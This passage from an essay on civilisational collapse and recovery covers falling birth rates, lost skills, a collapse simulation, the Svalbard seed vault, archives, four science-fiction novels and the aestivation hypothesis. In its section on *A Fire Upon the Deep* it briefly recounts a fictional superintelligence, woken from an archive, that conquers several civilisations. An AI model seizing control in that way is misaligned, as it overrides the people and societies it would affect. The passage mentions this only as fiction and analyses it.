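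One of Rodriguez's readers made a related objection, that groups with many children will eventually outnumber everyone else. Geruso and Spears reply that these groups' birth rates are falling too, and that many of their children leave. They cite a finding that in countries averaging fewer than three children per woman, differences between groups raise the average by only about 4%. That would lift an average of 1.66 to 1.73, still too low to stop the decline. This reply is good for the next few centuries, but weaker over the thousands of years Rodriguez considers. The greater danger may be a collapse that comes after a long decline, when there are fewer people to survive it.

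### When the last engineers die

Rodriguez thinks recovery becomes much harder once everyone who ran the old systems has died. How many of them survive the disaster itself depends on its size. Suppose 1,000 people have some rare skill and survival is random. If 99% of people die, about ten of the 1,000 should survive. If 99.99% die, the chance that any of them survives is less than 10%.

She takes some comfort that the most useful knowledge is usually the most widely shared. Far more people know that germs cause disease than can do brain surgery, and knowing about germs would save more lives. She also estimates that many chemists with doctorates would be left after a 99% loss. But no one person knows how to run an entire electricity grid, and the survivors who knew its various parts might live thousands of miles apart with no way to find one another.

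Surviving engineers would have to teach their skills while they and their pupils also grew food. Many of these skills require working equipment to teach. A turbine engineer can describe how a bearing sounds before it fails, but cannot teach apprentices to recognise the sound if no turbine is running. In Henrich's model, small isolated groups can lose difficult skills even while people are still teaching them. Rodriguez accepts that this would happen at first, but expects the losses to stop as the population grows.

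People can't always copy something just because they have an example of it. Builders mostly lost the ability to make concrete structures after Roman times and did not regain it until 1824, although the Pantheon was still standing. Rodriguez replies that survivors would also have books that explain how things work. She admits that books would not teach much of the tacit knowledge in medicine and science, but thinks they would teach the basics of staying alive. That seems right for hygiene and crop rotation, but it is harder to believe that books would teach survivors how to build modern chemical plants or make microchips.

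### A model of repeated collapse

Blanco, Haqq-Misra and Profitiliotis (2026), in *Projections of Earth's Technosphere*, simulated societies that collapse and recover over 1,000 years. They wanted to know what makes a civilisation last and how much of the time distant astronomers could detect one. They ran ten imagined futures 200 times each. In seven of the ten futures, society collapsed in every run.

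A society in the model starts with a stock of resources and uses a fixed amount each year. It collapses when the stock runs out or when a random disaster strikes. After a fixed number of dormant years, its stock returns to a certain fraction of the original and it becomes active again. Its technology level rises steadily in active years and drops at each collapse.

One scenario, S1, is an authoritarian world short of resources. It starts with 400 units and uses 1.2 a year. A collapse lasts 40 years, and 15% of the original stock then returns. Without random disasters, S1 develops as follows:

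1. The first stock lasts 400 / 1.2 = 333 years.
2. Society is dormant for 40 years.
3. It restarts with 15% of 400, or 60 units, which last 60 / 1.2 = 50 years.
4. Steps 2 and 3 repeat.

Over 1,000 years, the modeled society collapses eight times and is active for 683 years. After the first collapse, it is active for 50 years in every 90. In the full model, which includes random disasters, the first collapse comes after about 200 years on average, and there are nearly ten collapses in all.

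Blanco and colleagues conclude that the rate of resource use and the fraction of resources that returns are generally the most important influences, and they recommend storing knowledge and seeds to increase that fraction. But under their own rules, faster rebuilding matters more than a larger returning fraction in at least one scenario, S1 without random disasters. Across the ranges they tested, shortening the dormant period from 100 years to 5 increases active time from 53% to 94%, while raising the returning fraction from 10% to 80% increases it from 63% to 88%.

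The model also cannot test whether preserved knowledge helps a society recover. In the model, how much technology survives a collapse does not affect the resources a society has, how quickly it uses them or how long it stays dormant, so a society that kept every book would recover no faster than one that lost them all. Blanco and colleagues found that surviving technology had a negligible effect on their results and left it out of their comparison. This finding follows from how they built the model and is not evidence about whether real libraries would help.

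Blanco and colleagues also assume that every collapse ends on schedule and that the same share of resources comes back each time, however often society has already used it up. The second assumption might hold for forests or soil, but it does not hold for coal. They state that their values for collapse and recovery do not come from observation. The model is useful for seeing how such assumptions combine, but it does not independently support Rodriguez's estimates.

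### Seeds from Svalbard

ICARDA, the agricultural research centre, lost its seed collection near Aleppo to the war in Syria and rebuilt it from duplicates in Svalbard, which were kept in a store built for such recoveries. The collection included old farm varieties and wild relatives of crops such as wheat, barley, lentils and chickpeas. Breeders search these plants for traits such as drought resistance.

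Norway owns the vault there, but each seed collection still belongs to the organisation that sent it, and only that organisation can withdraw it. ICARDA made the vault's first withdrawal in 2015 and another in 2017. It took back about 92,000 samples across those two withdrawals and the rest in 2019.

After getting the boxes back, ICARDA's staff had to grow more seed, because a packet holds a few hundred seeds at most, too few to share with many breeders. Over several seasons, they sowed some of each sample, kept neighbouring varieties from mixing, harvested the new seed, then dried and tested it. By the time the vault announced the last withdrawal, they had sent back fresh seed of 37% of the samples in the original deposit.

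The rebuilding depended on many working institutions. Norway kept the vault cold and guarded, and ICARDA had records of what was in each packet. Aircraft carried the boxes, Lebanon and Morocco provided land, and donors paid the staff. After a global collapse, most of this would be missing. The frozen ground would keep the seeds cold for some time without power, but survivors would have to know that the vault existed and have a seagoing ship to reach it on its Arctic island.

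Blanco and colleagues cite the Svalbard seed vault, which holds over a million samples, as an example of how to speed recovery. It would probably do little to restart farming, since most survivors could find seed in barns and fields much closer to home. Its variety of seeds could matter more later, particularly if the climate had changed and local crops no longer grew well.

### Books, manuals and an archive on the Moon

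The world has about 2.6 million libraries, and Rodriguez counts about 80,000 in countries that have very dry regions and would probably stay out of a nuclear war. Many books would therefore survive the disaster itself. But if half of these 80,000 libraries became unreadable every hundred years, about 78 would be left after 1,000 years, and almost certainly none after 3,700, the end of her best-case range. Survivors would have no original books for most of her pessimistic range, yet she applies the same multiplier for books to the whole period.

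People would therefore have to copy the useful books within the first few centuries, as scribes in Constantinople and Baghdad did with Greek science, and keep teaching others to read them. Later Greeks could not read Mycenaean tablets, and a person who spoke only a distant descendant of English might have the same trouble with a chemistry textbook.

After the Second World War, James Conant, the president of Harvard, asked his chief librarian, Keyes Metcalf, about preserving a record of civilisation. Metcalf drew up a rough plan to microfilm the 500,000 most important volumes, about 250 million pages, and Conant suggested burying perhaps ten copies around the country. They dropped the idea because news of it could have caused panic, and because they thought enough books would survive in university towns that no bomb would hit. They were probably right that enough books would survive, but survivors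 would still have had to find the useful pages among the 250 million.

A short practical manual like Dartnell's avoids that problem. It is also cheap enough to print in large numbers and keep in many places, so survivors would be more likely to find one. But a single volume can only outline most processes, and no book can replace practice. The best archive for a restart might be many copies of such a manual, each stored with basic tools and measuring instruments, in places where people already live. Blanco and colleagues point out that survivors would also need to work out what an archive meant. They suggest borrowing from research on how to warn people in the distant future about buried nuclear waste.

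In 2018, Alexey Turchin and David Denkenberger proposed storing data and human DNA under the surface of the Moon, with a pattern of craters or trenches to mark the place. Documents could last far longer there than on Earth, because the Moon has no rain, mould or looters. But survivors would have to rebuild industry before they could make the spacecraft needed to collect them. Turchin and Denkenberger intended the archive for another intelligent species that might evolve on Earth if humans died out, and might find it perhaps a hundred million years later. The Arch Mission Foundation, an American non-profit, has already sent a library of about 30 million pages to the Moon on thin nickel discs. The Israeli lander carrying it crashed in April 2019, and nobody has been able to check whether the discs survived.

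## Dormant powers and rebuilt civilisations in fiction

Novelists have written about stored knowledge that restarts a civilisation, and about stored dangers that return when somebody opens the wrong archive. Four well-known science fiction novels are rough models of recovery. In each, a carrier of the lost knowledge or danger survives, an event triggers its return, and something is still missing.

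| Novel | Carrier | Trigger | Missing condition | Outcome |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| *A Canticle for Leibowitz* (Walter M. Miller Jr., 1959) | Books and plans that monks copy | A monk builds a generator from a living scholar's theory | People who understand the texts | Industry returns, then nuclear war |
| *Foundation* (Isaac Asimov, 1951) | A settlement of scientists and engineers | The empire loses control of nearby kingdoms | Safety from those kingdoms | The settlement comes to dominate its region |
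| *The Mote in God's Eye* (Larry Niven and Jerry Pournelle, 1974) | Fortified museums | Each collapse | A way to limit population | Recovery, then another collapse |
| *A Fire Upon the Deep* (Vernor Vinge, 1992) | A data archive | Researchers open it | Somebody to run what it holds | A hostile intelligence conquers several civilisations |

### Plans that monks could not read

In *A Canticle for Leibowitz*, the survivors of a nuclear war turn against learning and kill almost anyone who can read. Isaac Leibowitz, an electrical engineer, founds an order of monks who hide, memorise and copy books. Six hundred years later the monks still copy the books but understand little of them. A novice finds a fallout shelter and takes "a Fallout" to be a kind of monster. The shelter contains a blueprint and what seems to be a shopping list, and the monks treat both as relics. The novice spends fifteen years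 making a decorated copy of the blueprint. Robbers then steal the copy, which they mistake for the original, and let him keep the blueprint.

After another six centuries, a monk builds a treadmill-powered generator to light a lamp. He credits the theories of a scholar outside the monastery, who later visits and makes several discoveries by reading the collection. The texts become useful only once somebody has worked out enough physics to follow them. By 3781 people have starships and nuclear weapons again, and they fight a second nuclear war. A few monks escape into space with the collection.

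The monks resemble the scribes who preserved Greek science, but most of that science survived where people were using it. A copyist who cannot follow a circuit diagram will not notice a misplaced line, so twelve centuries of copying would probably ruin many of the plans. The monks' motive is easier to believe. Zoroastrian priests, for example, kept reciting their oldest hymns long after people had stopped speaking the language.

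Miller had in mind the abbey of Monte Cassino in Italy, which his bomber crew helped destroy in 1944. The abbey's manuscripts survived because German officers had moved them to Rome a few months earlier.

The two wars in the novel are about 1,800 years apart, within Rodriguez's best-case range of 100 to 3,700 years for the return of industry. Miller spaced the three parts of his story to echo the Dark Ages, the Renaissance and modern times, so the match isn't evidence for Rodriguez's range.

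### An encyclopedia as a cover story

In *Foundation*, the mathematician Hari Seldon predicts that a galactic empire will fall and that 30,000 years of barbarism will follow. He hopes to cut this to 1,000 years. The government lets his followers settle on Terminus, a remote planet with few minerals, to write an encyclopedia of all knowledge. Fifty years later, a recording of Seldon reveals that the encyclopedia was a pretext for having a working community of scientists in the right place when the empire broke up.

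Terminus survives because its engineers still understand nuclear power and its stronger neighbours do not. Terminus supplies them with power stations and trains local priests to run the equipment as a religious duty, but does not teach them how it works. When one kingdom attacks, the kingdom loses its power supply and a hidden switch disables its best warship. Later, Terminus defeats a hostile republic with a trade embargo, because the republic has come to depend on its devices.

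Asimov's institution has good real counterparts. American weapons laboratories kept much of their skill after nuclear testing ended because they still had warheads to maintain, and ICARDA could use its stored seeds because its staff still knew how to grow them. The priests' position is also realistic, since people who inherit a machine they cannot repair depend on whoever can.

Seldon's plan succeeds because Asimov wrote it that way. It depends on predicting the politics of the next thousand years, which nobody can do in reality. Without that ability, the plan would be a bet on one small settlement with dangerous neighbours.

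### Museums for a species that keeps collapsing

The aliens in *The Mote in God's Eye*, whom humans call Moties, must become pregnant from time to time or die. Their population always outgrows its resources, and the resulting wars have repeatedly destroyed their civilisation over hundreds of thousands of years. Moties build museums to help survivors start again, and put them in the care of sterile "Keepers", who have no descendants to fight for. Moties regard anyone who thinks the cycle can be broken as insane. After human visitors discover the cycle, humans blockade the Moties' only route to other stars.

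The museums are like the seed vault in Svalbard or a manual for survivors, but they work far too reliably. Suppose a society always collapses eventually and has a 90% chance of recovering each time. Its chance of recovering from seven collapses in a row is below half. To have an even chance of recovering from a hundred, it would need a 99.3% chance each time. The museums would also have to survive every war, and enough fuel and metal would have to remain. Blanco and colleagues made a similar assumption when they let the same share of resources return after every collapse.

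The writer Theodore Sturgeon, who admired the book, doubted that such capable engineers would never have altered their biology to slow their population growth. Moties can make a male sterile with hormones, but any group that refused the treatment would soon outnumber the groups that accepted it, so the problem is at least partly political. The same argument is weaker for human birth rates, because children often do not keep their parents' habits, whereas a Motie's need to reproduce is physical.

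The Moties also keep reinventing an interstellar drive, and every ship that uses it disappears. The ships come out inside a giant star, and none has returned to report this. No museum could have preserved the explanation because no Motie ever knew it. The engineers who remade Fogbank had a similar problem with an impurity that the original makers had never known about.

### An archive that contained an enemy

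In *A Fire Upon the Deep*, human researchers hoping to learn from an abandoned archive open it and wake a superintelligent being later called the Blight. It takes over their laboratory, then several civilisations. One ship escapes with children and a countermeasure hidden among them.

Vinge's galaxy has zones with different physical laws, and advanced machine intelligence works only in the outer ones. The countermeasure destroys the Blight by expanding an inner zone over it. No copy of the Blight can run there, so the countermeasure does not need to find each one. The expansion also wrecks thousands of other civilisations that rely on the same technology, and trillions die.

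Apart from the zones, which are invented, the mechanism has real counterparts. A stored AI model can run again if somebody provides the computers, and the 1977 influenza strain probably came out of a freezer because someone was trying to protect people from a related virus. The damage done by the countermeasure is a much larger version of the problem Gruetzemacher raises about shutting down power and networks to stop an AI.

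The alien origin of the danger is more speculative, though scientists have considered it. In 2018 Michael Hippke and John Learned argued that nobody could be certain of making a complex message from another civilisation safe to open on a computer. Their argument gives no reason to expect such a message.

### How researchers have used such stories

Science fiction has inspired some researchers. The astronomer Carl Sagan praised *A Canticle for Leibowitz* in a 1978 article, five years before he and his colleagues published their first study of nuclear winter. In his television series *Cosmos*, he named an episode about messages from other civilisations after Asimov's encyclopedia. The Arch Mission Foundation began in 2018 by sending Asimov's *Foundation* trilogy into orbit around the Sun on a quartz disc, inside a car launched by SpaceX. It later tried to put a library on the Moon.

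Other uses come closer to treating a story as evidence. The AI researcher Eliezer Yudkowsky admits to doing this in *The Logical Fallacy of Generalization from Fictional Evidence* (2007). During a discussion of brain-computer interfaces, someone argued that the interfaces would not make people much more intelligent, citing a character in Vinge's *Marooned in Realtime* who had the most advanced technology but did not seem very powerful. Yudkowsky protested that the character had lost most of his hardware. He then realised that he was using facts about a fictional character to defend a claim about the future.

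Vinge was also a computer scientist, and in 1993 he published an essay arguing that machines would soon surpass human intelligence. He gives his reasons there, so readers can judge them. His novels are a poor guide to his forecast, because he may have weakened a character only to improve the plot.

### The case against fiction as evidence

Yudkowsky first used the phrase "generalization from fictional evidence" in a 2003 talk, according to the LessWrong entry of that name. One of his objections to reasoning from stories is that they contain no probabilities. Unlike a forecaster, a novelist can't say "I don't know" and has to choose one course of events and fill it with detail. Each detail makes the whole less likely. If a plot depends on ten independent events, each 80% likely, the chance of all ten is about 11%. Readers then give the whole scenario a short name, such as *The Matrix*, and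 discuss it as though it were one simple possibility.

He also argues that most of the work in forecasting is finding the few possibilities worth considering. He measures this work in bits of evidence, each of which halves the number of possibilities. Picking out one scenario among 2^100 takes 100 bits, and 98 bits would narrow the field to four. Someone who begins by asking whether *The Matrix* will come true has skipped those 98 bits. The film also frames the discussion as a war between people and machines, and viewers come to treat it like a historical precedent even though they know it is invented. Yudkowsky thinks the most damaging effect is that people who borrow an author's imagination stop using their own.

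The philosopher Nick Bostrom had earlier described a related problem, which he called "good-story bias", in *Existential Risks* (2002). If people's sense of what is realistic comes partly from films and novels, they will overestimate the likelihood of events that make a good story. Few films show humanity suddenly dying out without warning, although that may be much more likely than heroes defeating an invasion of robots. Bostrom suggested giving more credence to dull scenarios and less to dramatic ones. He presented the bias as a reasonable suspicion and did not measure it.

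H. G. Wells had made a similar complaint in his essay *The Extinction of Man*. He predicted that if a novelist wrote about the end of humanity, every reviewer in London would call the theme "utterly impossible".

The bias probably affects ideas about recovery too. All four novels include a dramatic return, because a story in which nothing came back would be hard to sell. Real capabilities often stay lost or fade quietly. Tasmanians never went back to making bone tools, and Iraq's nuclear programme decayed for twelve years while other governments suspected a revival. Readers of these novels may therefore overestimate what archives can restore and the threat from defeated enemies.

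### Novels as thought experiments

Philosophers have long argued over whether people can learn anything about the world from fiction. Sceptics point out that most statements in a novel are untrue and that its author does not claim they are true. One common reply, which Wolfgang Huemer discusses in *Engaging with Works of Fiction*, is that novels are thought experiments. A thought experiment uses an imaginary case to find out what follows from an idea, and nobody rejects one merely because the case never happened. Laboratory experiments are also artificial, since they isolate one feature to make it easier to see.

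Some philosophers accept a more limited role for fiction. In *In defence of fictional examples*, Fisher argues that examples from novels, films or games can be beneficial in some circumstances. In *Fiction Writing as Philosophical Methodology* (2024), Uckelman proposes that philosophers write fiction, especially speculative fiction, as a way of doing philosophy. Writing fiction seems useful for thinking about recovery, because a plan can simply state that survivors will use an archive, while a novelist has to decide who finds it, what they think it is and why they keep it.

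The comparison with thought experiments has limits. A philosopher usually removes every detail that does not bear on the question, and other philosophers then vary the case to test the conclusion. A novelist adds details to make the outcome believable, and most readers do not ask what would happen if those details were different.

Thought experiments are best at exposing assumptions, and a story only has to be coherent to do this. *A Canticle for Leibowitz* challenges the assumption that recovery ends the danger. The earlier formula for permanent loss, *p* × (1 − *Q*), treats a society that recovers as saved. If the society then faces the same risk again, its recovery has given it only one more period of safety. With *p* at 10% and *Q* at 90%, the chance of permanent loss is 1% in one period but about 63% over a hundred. *The Mote in God's Eye* adds that a society may restore everything except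 a solution to the problem that destroyed it.

Neither book gives any reason to think that *p* is 10% or that a second industrial society would repeat the first one's mistakes. Evidence for either claim has to come from outside the stories. The parts with real counterparts, such as Asimov's engineers and Miller's copyists who don't understand what they copy, are therefore more useful to a planner than Seldon's predictions or the Moties' endless recoveries.

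### Sleeping until the universe cools

In H. P. Lovecraft's horror fiction, ancient beings lie dormant until the time comes for them to return. Sandberg, Armstrong and Ćirković (2017) took the title of their paper, *That is not dead which can eternal lie*, from a Lovecraft couplet. They suggest that astronomers may see no aliens because advanced civilisations are aestivating, or sleeping through a hot season as some animals do.

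These civilisations would choose to go dormant, without having been defeated or lost anything. They have secured their territory, stored their resources and left machines on guard, so all five conditions for a return are in place before they go dormant.

The reason for waiting comes from the physics of computing. Erasing one bit of information in surroundings at temperature *T* uses at least

*E* = *kT* ln 2

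of energy, where *k* is a physical constant. A computer can in principle avoid most erasures by running every step reversibly, but it still has to correct errors, and this eventually means erasing something. The faint radiation that fills space is now about 2.7 degrees above absolute zero and cools as the universe expands. In about 1.4 trillion years it will approach a final temperature some 10^30 times lower. The same energy would then pay for 10^30 times as many erasures. At that rate, converting the Earth's mass to energy would support more computation than burning the whole observable universe today.

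Sandberg and colleagues also mention a more practical limit. Heat stops being the main source of errors at a hundred-millionth of a degree, which the universe should reach in around 270 billion years. By then the gain would be about 270 million-fold, still a large reward for a civilisation that can switch itself off and not experience the wait.

The hypothesis depends on six assumptions. Some civilisations must have matured long before ours, spread over large regions, learned to coordinate their members and become able to hold their territory. At least some must choose to sleep, and their sleep must be almost invisible. Even one wasteful, easily seen civilisation could undermine the explanation, so Sandberg and colleagues suggest that the sleepers' guards would stop newcomers from using up resources.

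The guards would have to last for an immense time. Sandberg and colleagues cite earlier work showing that a system can have a chance of lasting forever if it slowly adds backup copies. Suppose each copy has a 10% chance of failing in any century, and the survivors replace any losses. If the number of copies is fixed, they will eventually all fail in the same century. But if there are two copies for the first ten centuries, four until the hundredth, six until the thousandth and so on, the chance of lasting forever is about 90%. This works only if the copies fail independently and physics lets matter last that long.

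Astronomers can also test the hypothesis. Sleepers who wanted to save matter should prevent it from escaping into the space between galaxies, or gather galaxies into unusually massive groups. They would have little reason to put out the stars, because stars turn less than 0.1% of their mass into light. Nobody has seen engineering on the scale of galaxies. Sandberg and colleagues conclude that any sleepers nearby either care only about their own region or do not need its parts to stay in contact.

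Bennett, Hanson and Riedel (2019) reply in *Comment on 'The aestivation hypothesis for resolving Fermi's paradox'* that the physics gives no reason to wait for the universe to cool. They argue that computers use up order, or negentropy, and that one bit of order erases one bit of error at any temperature. The calculation by Sandberg and colleagues assumes that the waste heat must go into the background radiation, but the universe is still full of objects at different temperatures. A civilisation would lose nothing by running an engine between two of them today, using the work to erase bits and putting the waste heat into the colder one.

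Waiting would pay only after a civilisation had controlled all the matter it could reach and brought it to one temperature. Bennett and colleagues calculate how many bits it could then erase by letting its store of matter cool to the temperature of space. The number is proportional to

*r* − 1 − ln *r*,

where *r* is the temperature of the store divided by that of space. If *r* is 100, the result is about 94. If the civilisation waits until space is a hundred times colder, *r* is 10,000 and the result is about 9,990, or 106 times as much. A civilisation that uses the difference at once and then keeps pace with the cooling gets only the first 94, because the tiny differences that appear later yield almost nothing.

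Even then, a civilisation could postpone the wait by enclosing some of the background radiation in containers to use as another cold store. Bennett and colleagues conclude that the falling temperature gives it an extra reason to seize as much of the universe as it can.

Sandberg and colleagues anticipated part of this objection. They wrote that an ordered store of something other than energy could be used to erase information, but presumed that making one would take work unless nature provided it. Bennett and colleagues reply that nature has provided a great deal of such order. This seems to refute the claim that waiting multiplies what a civilisation can compute with the resources around it now. Civilisations might still sleep for other reasons, and Bennett and colleagues warn that a more realistic model of the expanding universe might invalidate both calculations.
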